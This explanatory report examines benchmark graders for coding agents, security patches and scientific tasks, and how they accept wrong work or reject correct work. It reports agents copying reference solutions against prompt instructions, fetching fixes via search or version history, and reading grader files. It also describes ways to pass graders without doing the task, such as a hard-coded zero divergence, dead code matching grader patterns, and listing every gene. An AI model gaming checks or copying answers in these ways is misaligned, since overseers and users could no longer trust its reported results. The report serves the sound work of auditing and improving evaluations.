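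The paper's leading example, the task django-10973, raises this problem. Yu and colleagues summarise the issue as a request that Django start the command-line program for a PostgreSQL database with the Python function `subprocess.run` and pass the password in an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the gold patch converts the password with `str(passwd)`. Twenty-five agent patches pass `passwd` unchanged, which works when the password is a string, the only case in the original test. They fail the new test, which uses an integer.

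That summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords that are not strings. The conversion is needed because of how `subprocess.run` works, and only if someone enters a numeric password in Django's settings without quotation marks. The 25 patches are correct by the written specification and wrong only if judged against the behaviour of the reference solution.

The case against these patches would be stronger if Django's old code had accepted integer passwords, since the patches would then break a setup that used to work. Yu and colleagues do not show that it did, so these patches belong with the 51 that Wang and colleagues could not judge.

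Other rejections are easier to defend. The documentation tool Sphinx has a function that turns parsed Python code back into text. One agent's patch made it print the valid expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, which is a syntax error. In a Pylint task, an agent miscounted a position in the list of folders that Python searches, so its patch left in a folder that Pylint was supposed to remove.

### Why the estimates differ

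| Method | Passing patches examined | Share rejected, different or wrong |
|---|---|---:|
| Wang and colleagues, all developer tests | 877 from 3 agents | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, estimate after hand inspection | 877 from 3 agents | 11.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, any difference PatchDiff found | 877 from 3 agents | 29.6% |
| *UTBoost* tests, as rerun for SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1.0% |
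| SWE-ABS, no rejections counted on the 53 tasks | 11,041 from 30 agents | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS, all tasks | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% |

SWE-ABS's 50.2% is a share of tasks, so it does not belong in this table. A task counts toward that figure if one agent's patch fails, even if the other 29 agents' patches are fine. The new tests rejected an average of about nine patches per task across the 251 tasks.

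The methods also differ in how well they can find errors. The developers' existing tests can only catch damage to features they already cover. SWE-ABS used a strong model to write new tests, but it made one suite per task without using the agents' patches. PatchDiff used a much smaller model but gave it each agent's patch, so the tests could target whatever that patch did differently. This helps explain why PatchDiff flagged the largest share.

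The studies also treat unclear cases differently. Wang and colleagues classed a patch as undecided when the issue did not make clear which behaviour was right. SWE-ABS has no such category, so an ambiguous case counts as wrong if the patch fails a new test that checks the disputed behaviour. This could account for much of the gap between 11% and 19.8%. The agents were different too. The three in the earlier study scored between 53% and 62%, and the 30 in SWE-ABS scored between 70% and 79%.

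On this evidence, roughly one in ten passing patches from the agents that Wang and colleagues studied was clearly wrong. The SWE-ABS figure of one in five is best read as the share of patches that differ from the reference solution in a way the new tests could detect. Some of those patches are defensible, and the paper's checks do not show how many. None of these studies covered the further standard of whether a project's maintainers would have merged the code.

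### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported.

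The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks.

| Main fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---:|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check features that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. The research institute Epoch AI gives a lower estimate of 5% to 10% for the share of Verified's tasks that are invalid, and notes that the answer depends on how strictly one judges them.

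These faults mainly lower scores, whereas Wang and colleagues and SWE-ABS found errors that raise them. The audit also provides little evidence about false acceptance, because tasks that models usually fail yield few passing patches to check.

Contamination can also affect scores, because a model that remembers a fix can pass a test that would reject other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

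### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

That recommendation lasted about five months. The best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

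OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories. Two are the overly strict tests and the low-coverage tests already described. The third is instructions that omit requirements which the hidden tests enforce and an agent could not reasonably infer. The fourth is misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project, in which the task description specified one space but the test required two.

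Of these faults, only low coverage directly lets incorrect code pass. It was the engineers' most common choice of main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. In the agent review, the figure was 4.1%, or about 30 tasks. By either count, most of the broken tasks have faults that tend to make correct work fail.

These figures are low compared with the SWE-ABS result for Pro, where new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 97 of 150 sampled tasks. OpenAI was looking for faults serious enough to break a task, while SWE-ABS counts a task if one patch from any of 13 agents fails one new test. OpenAI's filter also used records of failed attempts, which can reveal tests that are too strict, but a wrong patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate. The audit therefore probably undercounts weak tests, so the 9.4% should not be read as an upper limit.

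After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It named no replacement and called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically to test models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June, according to The Decoder. It did so because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's commit history, the record of changes to its code.

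## Patches that pass the check but fail the maintainers' standard

Maintainers expect more of a patch than passing the tests, because they have to look after the code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked maintainers to review agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified. Researchers at Northwestern University ran agents' patches for security bugs against the tests that maintainers had written for the same bugs. In both studies, about a third or more of the patches that passed the usual check failed the maintainers' review or tests. Some of those patches were sound, since maintainers also reject code for its style and their tests can require details that a correct fix could handle differently.

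### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx and one maintains pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. SWE-bench's tests had passed 265 of the patches, and METR used the other 31 to look for correct work that the tests had rejected.

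The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood when the issue was open. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. They could not run the project's automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR made things easier for the agents by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

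The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches, mixed in with the AI ones, that the projects had originally merged. They accepted only 68% of these human patches, but rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Much of the disagreement is therefore about finishing touches, on which careful reviewers may differ.

### Adjusting for the 68%

METR treats 68% as the score good work would get from these reviewers and divides each model's merge rate by it. If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and the maintainers would merge its patches on 34%, its adjusted merge rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The test score stays at 60% because every human patch passes the tests, so the gap between the two shrinks from 26 points to 10.

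Across the five models, the test score exceeded the adjusted merge rate by an average of 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

The adjustment is rough. The 68% baseline comes from a sample of 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's standard errors don't include. METR's averages imply a gap of about 16 points if the true baseline is 55%, and about 30 points if it is 81%. The reviewers may also have recognised patches that were already in their projects, which would inflate both the baseline and the gap, but a gap would remain at any plausible baseline.

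The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the size of their gaps could reflect either the project's standards or the reviewer's own strictness.

METR's main calculation assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had the maintainers review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. The tests had rejected valid work for one of those issues (3.7%). This is a share of issues with failing patches, so it does not measure *r*. METR also did not pick the patches at random, and the figure may well be too low, given how many overly strict tests OpenAI found in Verified. Correcting for the 3.7% barely changes METR's result.

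The evidence on the trend is much weaker. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. If that difference is real, the tests overstate progress as well as the current level. But when METR dropped GPT-5 and kept only the models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. Five models are too few to establish whether the gap is widening.

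### Defects and matters of style

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch. "Core functionality" meant that the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs, "breaks other code" meant that it damaged something unrelated, and "code quality" meant that it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are plainly defects, because a patch rejected for code quality may still do exactly what the issue asks.

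METR's "roughly half" is not comparable to the estimates that 8% to 20% of passing SWE-bench patches are wrong, because it measures how much passing work a maintainer would reject for any reason. METR plots the reasons for rejection by model but does not give an overall share for defects. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed a meaningful part of the rejections to basic functional errors.

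The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but more of the passing patches had faults in core functionality. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches merged, but many of its failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Claude models. Test scores cannot measure most of these differences, including Opus 4's poor code quality and Sonnet 4.5's improvement on it.

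An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found a similar pattern on harder tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis, and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and found none fit to merge. Of those four, one had a fault in core functionality, three had inadequate documentation, and all lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed, on tasks that took the original developers 1.3 hours.

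That study applied a stricter standard than the 2026 study, which did not count missing tests against a patch. The human patches in the earlier study were also larger, changing over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample. Four passing patches are too few to support a percentage, but they show that code can do what was asked and still need a lot of work.

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer normally revises a patch after getting comments. A better prompt might also have prevented many of the style complaints. METR adds that it studied part of one benchmark, with one set of agent tools, and that maintainers' standards may change as agents write more of the code.

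A maintainer's approval is a stricter standard than a test suite, but maintainers also accept some faulty work, so its *f* is above zero. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and found that their odds of being fixed later were 1.62 times those of human-written ones in the same repositories. If 10% of human merges needed a fix, about 15% of agent merges would. At the time of merging, the ones that later needed fixing looked much like the rest.

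### From 50 minutes to 8

METR's "time horizon" for a model is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR recalculated the time horizons of the five models, once using the tests to judge success and once using the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon under the tests (minutes) | Horizon under maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---:|---:|
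| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR calls this roughly a sevenfold overstatement. The ratio looks far more dramatic than a gap of 24 points, and part of the reason lies in the method. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

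*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*b*)

where *t* is the task's length, *T* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success declines. Suppose a stricter grader cuts the success rate on some length of task from 70% to 40%. The odds of success fall from 7:3 to 2:3, a factor of 3.5. If *b* is 1, the horizon also falls by a factor of 3.5. If *b* is 0.5, it falls by a factor of 3.5², or about 12. The flatter the curve, the more a given drop in scores shortens the horizon.

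SWE-bench's tasks are a poor basis for such a curve because they cover a narrow range of lengths, and the benchmark records each length only as a band, such as 15 minutes to an hour. METR had to extrapolate to find some of the 50% points. It describes no adjustment for the 68% baseline in this calculation, so some of the drop probably reflects the reviewers' disagreements over good work. METR concludes that the tests greatly overstate horizons, and that the data cannot show whether horizons grow more slowly under maintainers' review.

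Joel Becker, one of the researchers, has argued that such gaps matter less than they seem to, because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a sevenfold gap amounts to a lag of about 8 to 17 months. His argument depends on horizons judged by maintainers growing as fast as horizons judged by tests, and METR could not determine from its data whether they do.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. The Decoder pointed out that stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, were already in wide use when the results appeared. The 24-point gap shouldn't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026.

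### Security patches that only stop the crash

Security repair benchmarks often use a simpler check than SWE-bench does. Each task comes with a proof of concept, an input that makes the vulnerable program crash. The grader rebuilds the program with the agent's patch, runs that input again, and passes the patch if the program no longer crashes.

*PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passes this check on 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, a set of vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The paper gives two reasons to doubt that the model repairs bugs this well. The vulnerabilities are public, so the model may remember the developers' patches, and a patch can suppress one crash without making the program sound.

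Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, the Northwestern study, measured how often a patch that stops the crash fails a fuller check. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects in C/C++, Go and Rust, and kept only bugs whose original fix came with new or substantially changed tests. Each agent patch went through four checks:

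1. The program must build.
2. The proof of concept must not trigger the crash in any of ten runs, since some bugs appear only occasionally.
3. The project's existing tests must pass.
4. The tests that the maintainers added with their own fix must pass.

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes maintainers' new tests | Share of crash-stopping patches that fail the new tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
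| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7 wrote patches that stopped the crash on 101 of the 112 bugs, but 33 of those patches failed the maintainers' tests. Nearly all of the patches passed the existing tests, so those tests were little help in telling them apart.

Le and colleagues found that from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the share of crashes stopped rose by 12.5 points and the share passing the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9. The gap between the two remains wide, but it narrowed with the newest model. These results do not support their conclusion that newer models are improving mainly at suppressing symptoms and only marginally at satisfying the maintainers' tests.

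### The PHP `range()` bug

One of the 112 bugs shows what the maintainers' tests add. In the language PHP, `range()` returns the list of values between two endpoints. Calling `range(9.9, [])`, with an empty list as the second endpoint, crashed the interpreter.

PHP gives each type of value an internal number. The old code checked whether both endpoints were strings by adding their type numbers and comparing the sum with the total for two strings. An array has a higher type number than a string, so an array paired with a numeric endpoint could reach the same total. The code then treated both endpoints as strings, tried to read text that did not exist, and crashed.

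The PHP developers replaced the addition with a direct check of the two types. A more defensive patch would keep the addition and, just before the dangerous step, raise an error unless both endpoints are strings. Either patch stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests.

But PHP deliberately allows `range` to take a number and a string together. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should convert the string to a number and return a numeric list. It does so with the developers' patch but raises an error with the defensive one. The test the developers added makes this call and checks for the exact list, so only their patch passes.

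Here the maintainers' test checks a feature that PHP's users may rely on, and the defensive patch is defective by any reasonable standard. Le and colleagues also argue that a patch which stops the crash but breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance. That is too strong as a general rule, since someone whose server is under attack may gladly give up an unusual use of `range()` to stop the attack. The argument does apply to patches that still let a slightly different input trigger the underlying flaw.

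### What moved the scores, and the answers agents found

Giving the agent more information also improved its results on the crash check much more than on the maintainers' tests. In one experiment on the 62 Go bugs, Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.0 the proof of concept as readable source code. It then stopped the crash on 59 bugs, up from 43, but passed the maintainers' tests on only 30, up from 26. In another experiment, telling the agent how to build and test the C and C++ programs raised the share of crashes stopped from 72% to 92%. The share passing the maintainers' tests rose from 28% to 36%, or two more bugs out of 25. The same model could therefore score very differently on two benchmarks because one supplied better instructions.

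These are single runs on a small, carefully chosen set of bugs. Projects that add tests with their fixes are probably better maintained than most, and Le and colleagues do not claim that their pass rates apply to security bugs in general.

In separate trials with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5, agents found the answers in the test setup. With web search on, an agent working on the Go package xz fetched the maintainers' fix within its first four actions. Another agent had the full version history of bluemonday, a tool that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug report mentioned an earlier issue, and the agent searched the history for that issue and found a commit with the same change. In an early version of the setup, an agent could read the grader's files and submitted edits identical to the real PHP fix for a different bug.

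The patches for xz and bluemonday passed the maintainers' tests, so a stricter test does not protect against copying, which is a wider problem in agent benchmarks. The researchers' standard setup disables web search, removes the version history and blocks the agent's access to the answer files. Le and colleagues acknowledge that searching the history was sensible in bluemonday's case, since a human developer would have looked there too.

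Agents often copy the reference solution when the setup allows it. In their paper on *AuraForge*, a system that writes security tests, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,174 runs on coding tasks in which the agent had access to the repository's history and the network. In 16% of the runs, the agent retrieved the reference solution, mostly from the history, although the prompt forbade it.

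The Northwestern setup also failed correct work. One agent properly fixed a bug in the web framework Fiber and, following good practice, updated a test to cover it. The maintainers' new test changed the same lines, so the grader could not insert it and recorded a failure. Such collisions affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run, until the researchers began restoring the test files before adding the maintainers' tests. In other runs, Claude Code tried to consult a second model before each command, but the setup had no connection to that model. Every command stalled for about two minutes, and slow projects could run out of time regardless of the agent's ability.

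### Six complex vulnerabilities

A 2026 study by the password and security software company 1Password, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, supports the same conclusion with weaker evidence. It covers 6,480 patches by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but these address only six vulnerabilities, in software such as the Linux kernel and Google Chrome. The researchers chose bugs whose fixes touched several parts of the code and that were disclosed between March and May 2026, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

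After excluding 400 attempts in which the model appeared to look for the official patch, they sorted the rest by outcome:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---:|
| Vulnerability fixed, no other change in behaviour | 26.0% |
| Vulnerability fixed, but unrelated behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Vulnerability left open, new one added, or both | 53.9% |

TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* breaks down the last group: 49.3% of all patches left at least one route of attack open, 2.3% fixed the original vulnerability but added a new one, and 2.2% both left a route open and added a new vulnerability.

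Patches in the second row of the table, like the defensive one for `range()`, block the attack but also stop some legitimate input from working. The researchers also judged more than a third of the patches in the first two rows to be fragile. For example, in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, an attacker could send text that the program would execute as an expression. Both models often neutralized certain characters in the text before it reached the unsafe component. Replacing the component with a restricted one is a sturdier fix because it works whichever characters the attacker tries.

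1Password deliberately gave some of the attempts wrong information about the bug or its fix, so the 26% should not be taken as the models' normal success rate. The share of clean fixes was 31% with correct guidance and 15% with incorrect guidance. After publication, critics told the company that its cost limits and default settings may also have held the agents back.

The grading is a further weakness. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that the two models that wrote the patches also graded them, with the official fix as a baseline. Both models graded each patch, the researchers averaged the two grades, and people reviewed any disagreements. An error that both models made would not show up as a disagreement. Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running them instead of inspecting the code, and to leave the final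 review to experts. The study also does not report how many bad patches a crash check would have passed, so it gives no estimate of *f*.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* keeps a separate category for patches that pass every automated check but fail to fix the bug, which the team identifies by hand. In an earlier evaluation on the same 63 vulnerabilities, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced correct patches for 33. Team Atlanta reports that newer agents have improved steadily since then.

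### When maintainers' tests reject valid fixes

Like the SWE-bench tests that OpenAI audited, maintainers' security tests can fail valid fixes. If this happens often, part of the gap that Le and colleagues measured comes from the tests rather than the patches.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues provide the best estimate of how often this happens. Their tasks involve writing features, not repairing bugs. They take a real project, remove a feature that once had a vulnerability, and have an agent rewrite it from a description that does not mention the vulnerability. They ran two sets of security tests on each of 2,450 solutions that worked as requested, using the tests the maintainers wrote with the original fix and new ones written by AuraForge.

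*AuraForge* uses "false positive" for a false rejection, so its claim to have cut false positives by 83% concerns *r*.

| Tests written by | Secure solutions rejected (*r*) | Vulnerable solutions accepted (*f*) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maintainers | 106 of 635 (16.7%) | 30 of 1,815 (1.7%) |
| AuraForge | 18 of 635 (2.8%) | 25 of 1,815 (1.4%) |

The maintainers' tests rarely passed a vulnerable solution, but they rejected about one in six secure solutions. On 33 of the 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the tests rejected every secure solution.

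The researchers read every wrong verdict to find its cause. In 68 of the 106 false rejections, the test required a detail of the historical fix that was not needed for security. In another 9, it required protection against a related weakness outside the vulnerability. Most of the remaining 29 involved a requirement unrelated to security or a test with unstable results. Of the 30 vulnerable solutions that passed, 23 did so because the test checked only one input or one path through the code.

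A test can fail a patch because of a detail, as in a case from Keras, a library for building neural networks. Keras has a "safe mode" that is supposed to load model files without ever running code hidden in them, but a bug let such code run. The maintainers fixed this by blocking the affected kind of file and raising an error that contains the words "arbitrary code execution". One agent's solution blocked the same file but worded the error differently. Another loaded it through a restricted reader that cannot run hidden code. Both solutions stopped the attack but failed the maintainers' test, which checks for that error and that phrase.

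The HTML standard defines six heading levels, `<h1>` to `<h6>`, but markdownify, which converts web pages to plain formatted text, accepted any number and printed that many `#` signs. A tag such as `<h2000000000>` could therefore exhaust the computer's memory. The maintainers' fix treats any level above six as level six, and their test requires this for `<h10>`. Four agent solutions instead printed the text without a heading, which is equally safe, and no standard defines how an `<h10>` should look.

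The tests for `range()` and `<h10>` both compare a patch's output with the developers' choice, but only PHP's developers, not markdownify's, had promised users the behaviour being tested. Deciding whether a failed maintainers' test reveals a defect requires looking for such a promise in each case, because neither a crash check nor a pass rate shows whether one exists.

The AuraForge figures also have limits. The two sets of tests agreed on 93% of the solutions, and the researchers treated those shared results as correct, so they would have missed any error common to both sets. A model attacked each of the other 179 solutions and classified it as secure or insecure. People checked 33 of these classifications and overturned two. The researchers also had an interest in showing that their tests were better than the maintainers'.

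Even so, the Northwestern result can be roughly corrected by assuming that the maintainers' tests there had the same *r* of 16.7% and *f* of 1.7%. Of the 112 patches by Opus 4.7, 68 passed those tests, which would imply that about 81 were correct. The crash check passed 101, so about 20 of the patches it accepted would still be wrong, instead of 33. The true number could be higher or lower, because the tasks differ and the Northwestern maintainers' tests check intended behaviour as well as security.

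False rejections explain even less of the gap on new code. Wang, Zhao and colleagues report that on SusVibes, a set of 186 Python feature-writing tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked as requested 84.4% of the time but both worked and passed the security tests only 21.5% of the time. Correcting for the same error rates would raise the 21.5% to about 25%.

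## How graders of scientific code and data analysis pass wrong results

Graders of scientific work often check a number, a table or a data file. A plausible number is weak evidence that an agent did the science, because the agent may have used an invalid method that happened to land near the answer, hard-coded a value, or copied a formula from the task's instructions.

A task from TB-Science, a set of research tasks for agents, shows that a plausible answer can be weak evidence that a program works. The agent must write a program that uses ultrasonic signals between 12 sensors to locate damage on a plate 40 cm square. The starting files include a placeholder program that always returns the centre of the plate. The official test runs the agent's program on seven recordings of damaged plates and requires an error of at most 2 cm on each, so the placeholder fails.

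Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent write another grader for the same task. That grader used only recordings of a healthy plate, which has no damage to locate, so it could check little more than whether the program returned a point on the plate, and the placeholder passed. A random guess has less than a 1% chance of landing within 2 cm of the damage, so seven successes on the official test are strong evidence of a working method. Passing the agent's grader is no evidence of one, because any point on the plate satisfies it.

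### A fluid solver that never simulates a fluid

ReviveBench, the benchmark in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, includes 13 tasks in which an agent builds an engineering program from a written specification. The agent cannot read the graders. One task is to build a program that simulates fluid flow.

Such a program is called a solver. Engineers need solvers because most flows have no formula for the answer. A solver typically divides space into a grid of small cells and time into short steps. At each step, it uses the equations of motion to update each cell's velocity and pressure from the values in neighbouring cells.

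A standard check on a solver is the divergence of the velocity, which measures whether more fluid leaves a point than enters it. If *u* is the velocity in the *x* direction and *v* the velocity in the *y* direction, then in two dimensions

divergence = ∂*u*/∂*x* + ∂*v*/∂*y*.

In an incompressible fluid, the divergence must be zero everywhere. A faulty solver may create or destroy fluid, and a non-zero divergence reveals this error.

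ReviveBench's grader read the divergence from the agent's output instead of calculating it, and the specification gave exact formulas for the test flows. The 134-line program mentioned earlier could therefore pass by using those formulas and reporting a constant zero for the divergence. The agent's original version failed because it used the wrong name for one output. When the researchers corrected only that name in a copy, the copy got full marks.

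One of the test flows is the Taylor–Green vortex, a pattern of swirls that slowly dies away. A common form of its exact solution is

*u* = sin *x* cos *y* · e^(−2*νt*), *v* = −cos *x* sin *y* · e^(−2*νt*),

where *t* is time and *ν* is the fluid's viscosity. The two terms of the divergence are then cos *x* cos *y* and −cos *x* cos *y*, each multiplied by the same exponential, so they cancel. The constant zero was therefore the right value, but the program had not measured anything to get it.

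The researchers trace the fault to grading a self-reported quantity. They had avoided this in a circuit-layout task, where the grader recalculates the total wire length from the layout. But recalculating the divergence might not have caught the 134-line program, because velocities copied from the exact formula also have zero divergence. A task meant to require a solver needs at least one flow whose solution the agent cannot look up.

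Of the eight models that attempted the task, only the three strongest passed: Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The researchers read their code and found that all three had written real solvers, with their own grids and 477 to 1,560 lines of solver code. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the grader's exact checks showed this, but the researchers withdrew the claim because a program with no solver could get the same score.

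### Twelve circuits out of thirteen

Another ReviveBench task asks for a logic synthesizer, a program that turns a description of a circuit's behaviour into a network of logic gates. The grader uses a program called a SAT solver to search for an input on which the original design and the agent's circuit produce different outputs. If the search finds one, the agent's circuit is wrong. For a circuit without memory, a completed search that finds none proves that the two are equivalent.

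The grader had 13 designs and gave full marks if a synthesizer produced correct circuits for at least 90% of them. A synthesizer could therefore get full marks with 12 correct circuits (92%), even though the grader had proof that the thirteenth was wrong. Three of ReviveBench's criteria used this 90% rule.

A margin like this suits numerical comparisons, where two correct programs may give slightly different results because of rounding. But a synthesizer that gets one circuit in 13 wrong has a bug, and an engineer would have to check every circuit it produced.

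In the published results, a synthesizer that satisfies four of its five checks fails the task. Some other tasks still allow some failures. One asks for the software that runs an industrial controller, and the software's output must match a reference record exactly, but GLM-5.3 flash passed with 8 of 10 test cases correct. The paper states that a pass is not necessarily a perfect score, so a pass on this task means only that the software mostly works.

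### Code that the grader reads but never runs

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure agents on long, economically valuable tasks with verifiable outcomes. Each task has its own grading program. Zhang and colleagues audited 82 of these programs and confirmed faults in 27 by running test submissions. They found other faults only by reading the code, and they do not say which of the examples below they confirmed with test submissions.

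In one task, the agent performs a survival analysis, which studies how long it takes for an event such as death or relapse to occur. It writes the analysis in R, a programming language for statistics. The grader searches the script's text for five patterns but never runs the script. According to Zhang and colleagues, one line of code that never executes can satisfy all five, and the grader passes a solution whose survival times are random numbers.

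Suppose the grader's patterns are the names of five statistical functions. An agent could put all five names inside `if (FALSE) { ... }`, a block that R always skips, and the patterns would match although the script ran no analysis. Even a weak unit test runs the code on one input, but this grader would pass a script that crashes on its first line. It could also fail a sound analysis that uses functions with different names.

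### A gene list with no penalty for wrong genes

Differential expression analysis lists the genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples, such as tumours and healthy tissue. The list's precision is the share of its genes that truly differ, and its recall is the share of all truly differing genes that it includes. Listing every gene gives perfect recall, so a grader needs to measure precision to penalise false discoveries.

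The grader for one of the tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* calculates precision over the true genes only, which means that false discoveries cost nothing. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 genes truly differ:

| Submission | Genes listed | True genes listed | Precision | Precision over true genes only | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful analysis | 50 | 40 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Every gene | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 100% | 100% |

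Once the grader ignores the wrong genes, only correct ones remain, so any list with at least one true gene scores 100%. If the grader also measures recall, a list of every gene scores higher than the careful analysis, although 950 of its entries are wrong and a biologist would learn nothing from it.

Graders that check only totals can also pass wrong results. In one data-pipeline task, the agent loads transactions into a database and links each one to a customer. The grader compares five overall counts but doesn't check which customer each transaction is linked to. The counts can reveal lost or duplicated records, but they don't change when the agent links transactions to the wrong customers, so an agent can get full marks by assigning every transaction to "unknown customer".

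### Missing physical and mathematical checks

Two other graders in *Agents' Last Exam* leave out checks that their tasks require. In one task, the agent has to price options, which are rights to buy or sell something at a fixed price. The holder can exercise these options at any time before they expire, so the agent has to work out the exercise boundary. This is the market price at which exercising the option becomes better than waiting, and it changes as the expiry date approaches. The grader never compares the agent's boundary with the correct one.

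A correct option price does not show that the exercise boundary is right. The true price is the option's value under the best possible exercise rule, and near that maximum, a small error in the boundary lowers the value roughly in proportion to the square of the error. A grader that checks only the price can therefore pass a noticeably wrong boundary. An agent that priced the option correctly could even invent the boundary and still pass.

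The other grader covers the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of spins *s* that each equal +1 or −1. With no outside magnetic field, its energy is

*E* = −*J* Σ *sᵢsⱼ*,

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and *J* is the strength of their attraction. The grader checks no physical invariant, a relation that every correct simulation must satisfy. Such relations are easy to find. Flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, because each product *sᵢsⱼ* keeps its sign. On a square grid of *N* spins whose edges wrap around, there are 2*N* neighbouring pairs, so the energy must lie between −2*JN* and 2*JN*. Without checks like these, a grader may accept results that no such magnet could produce.

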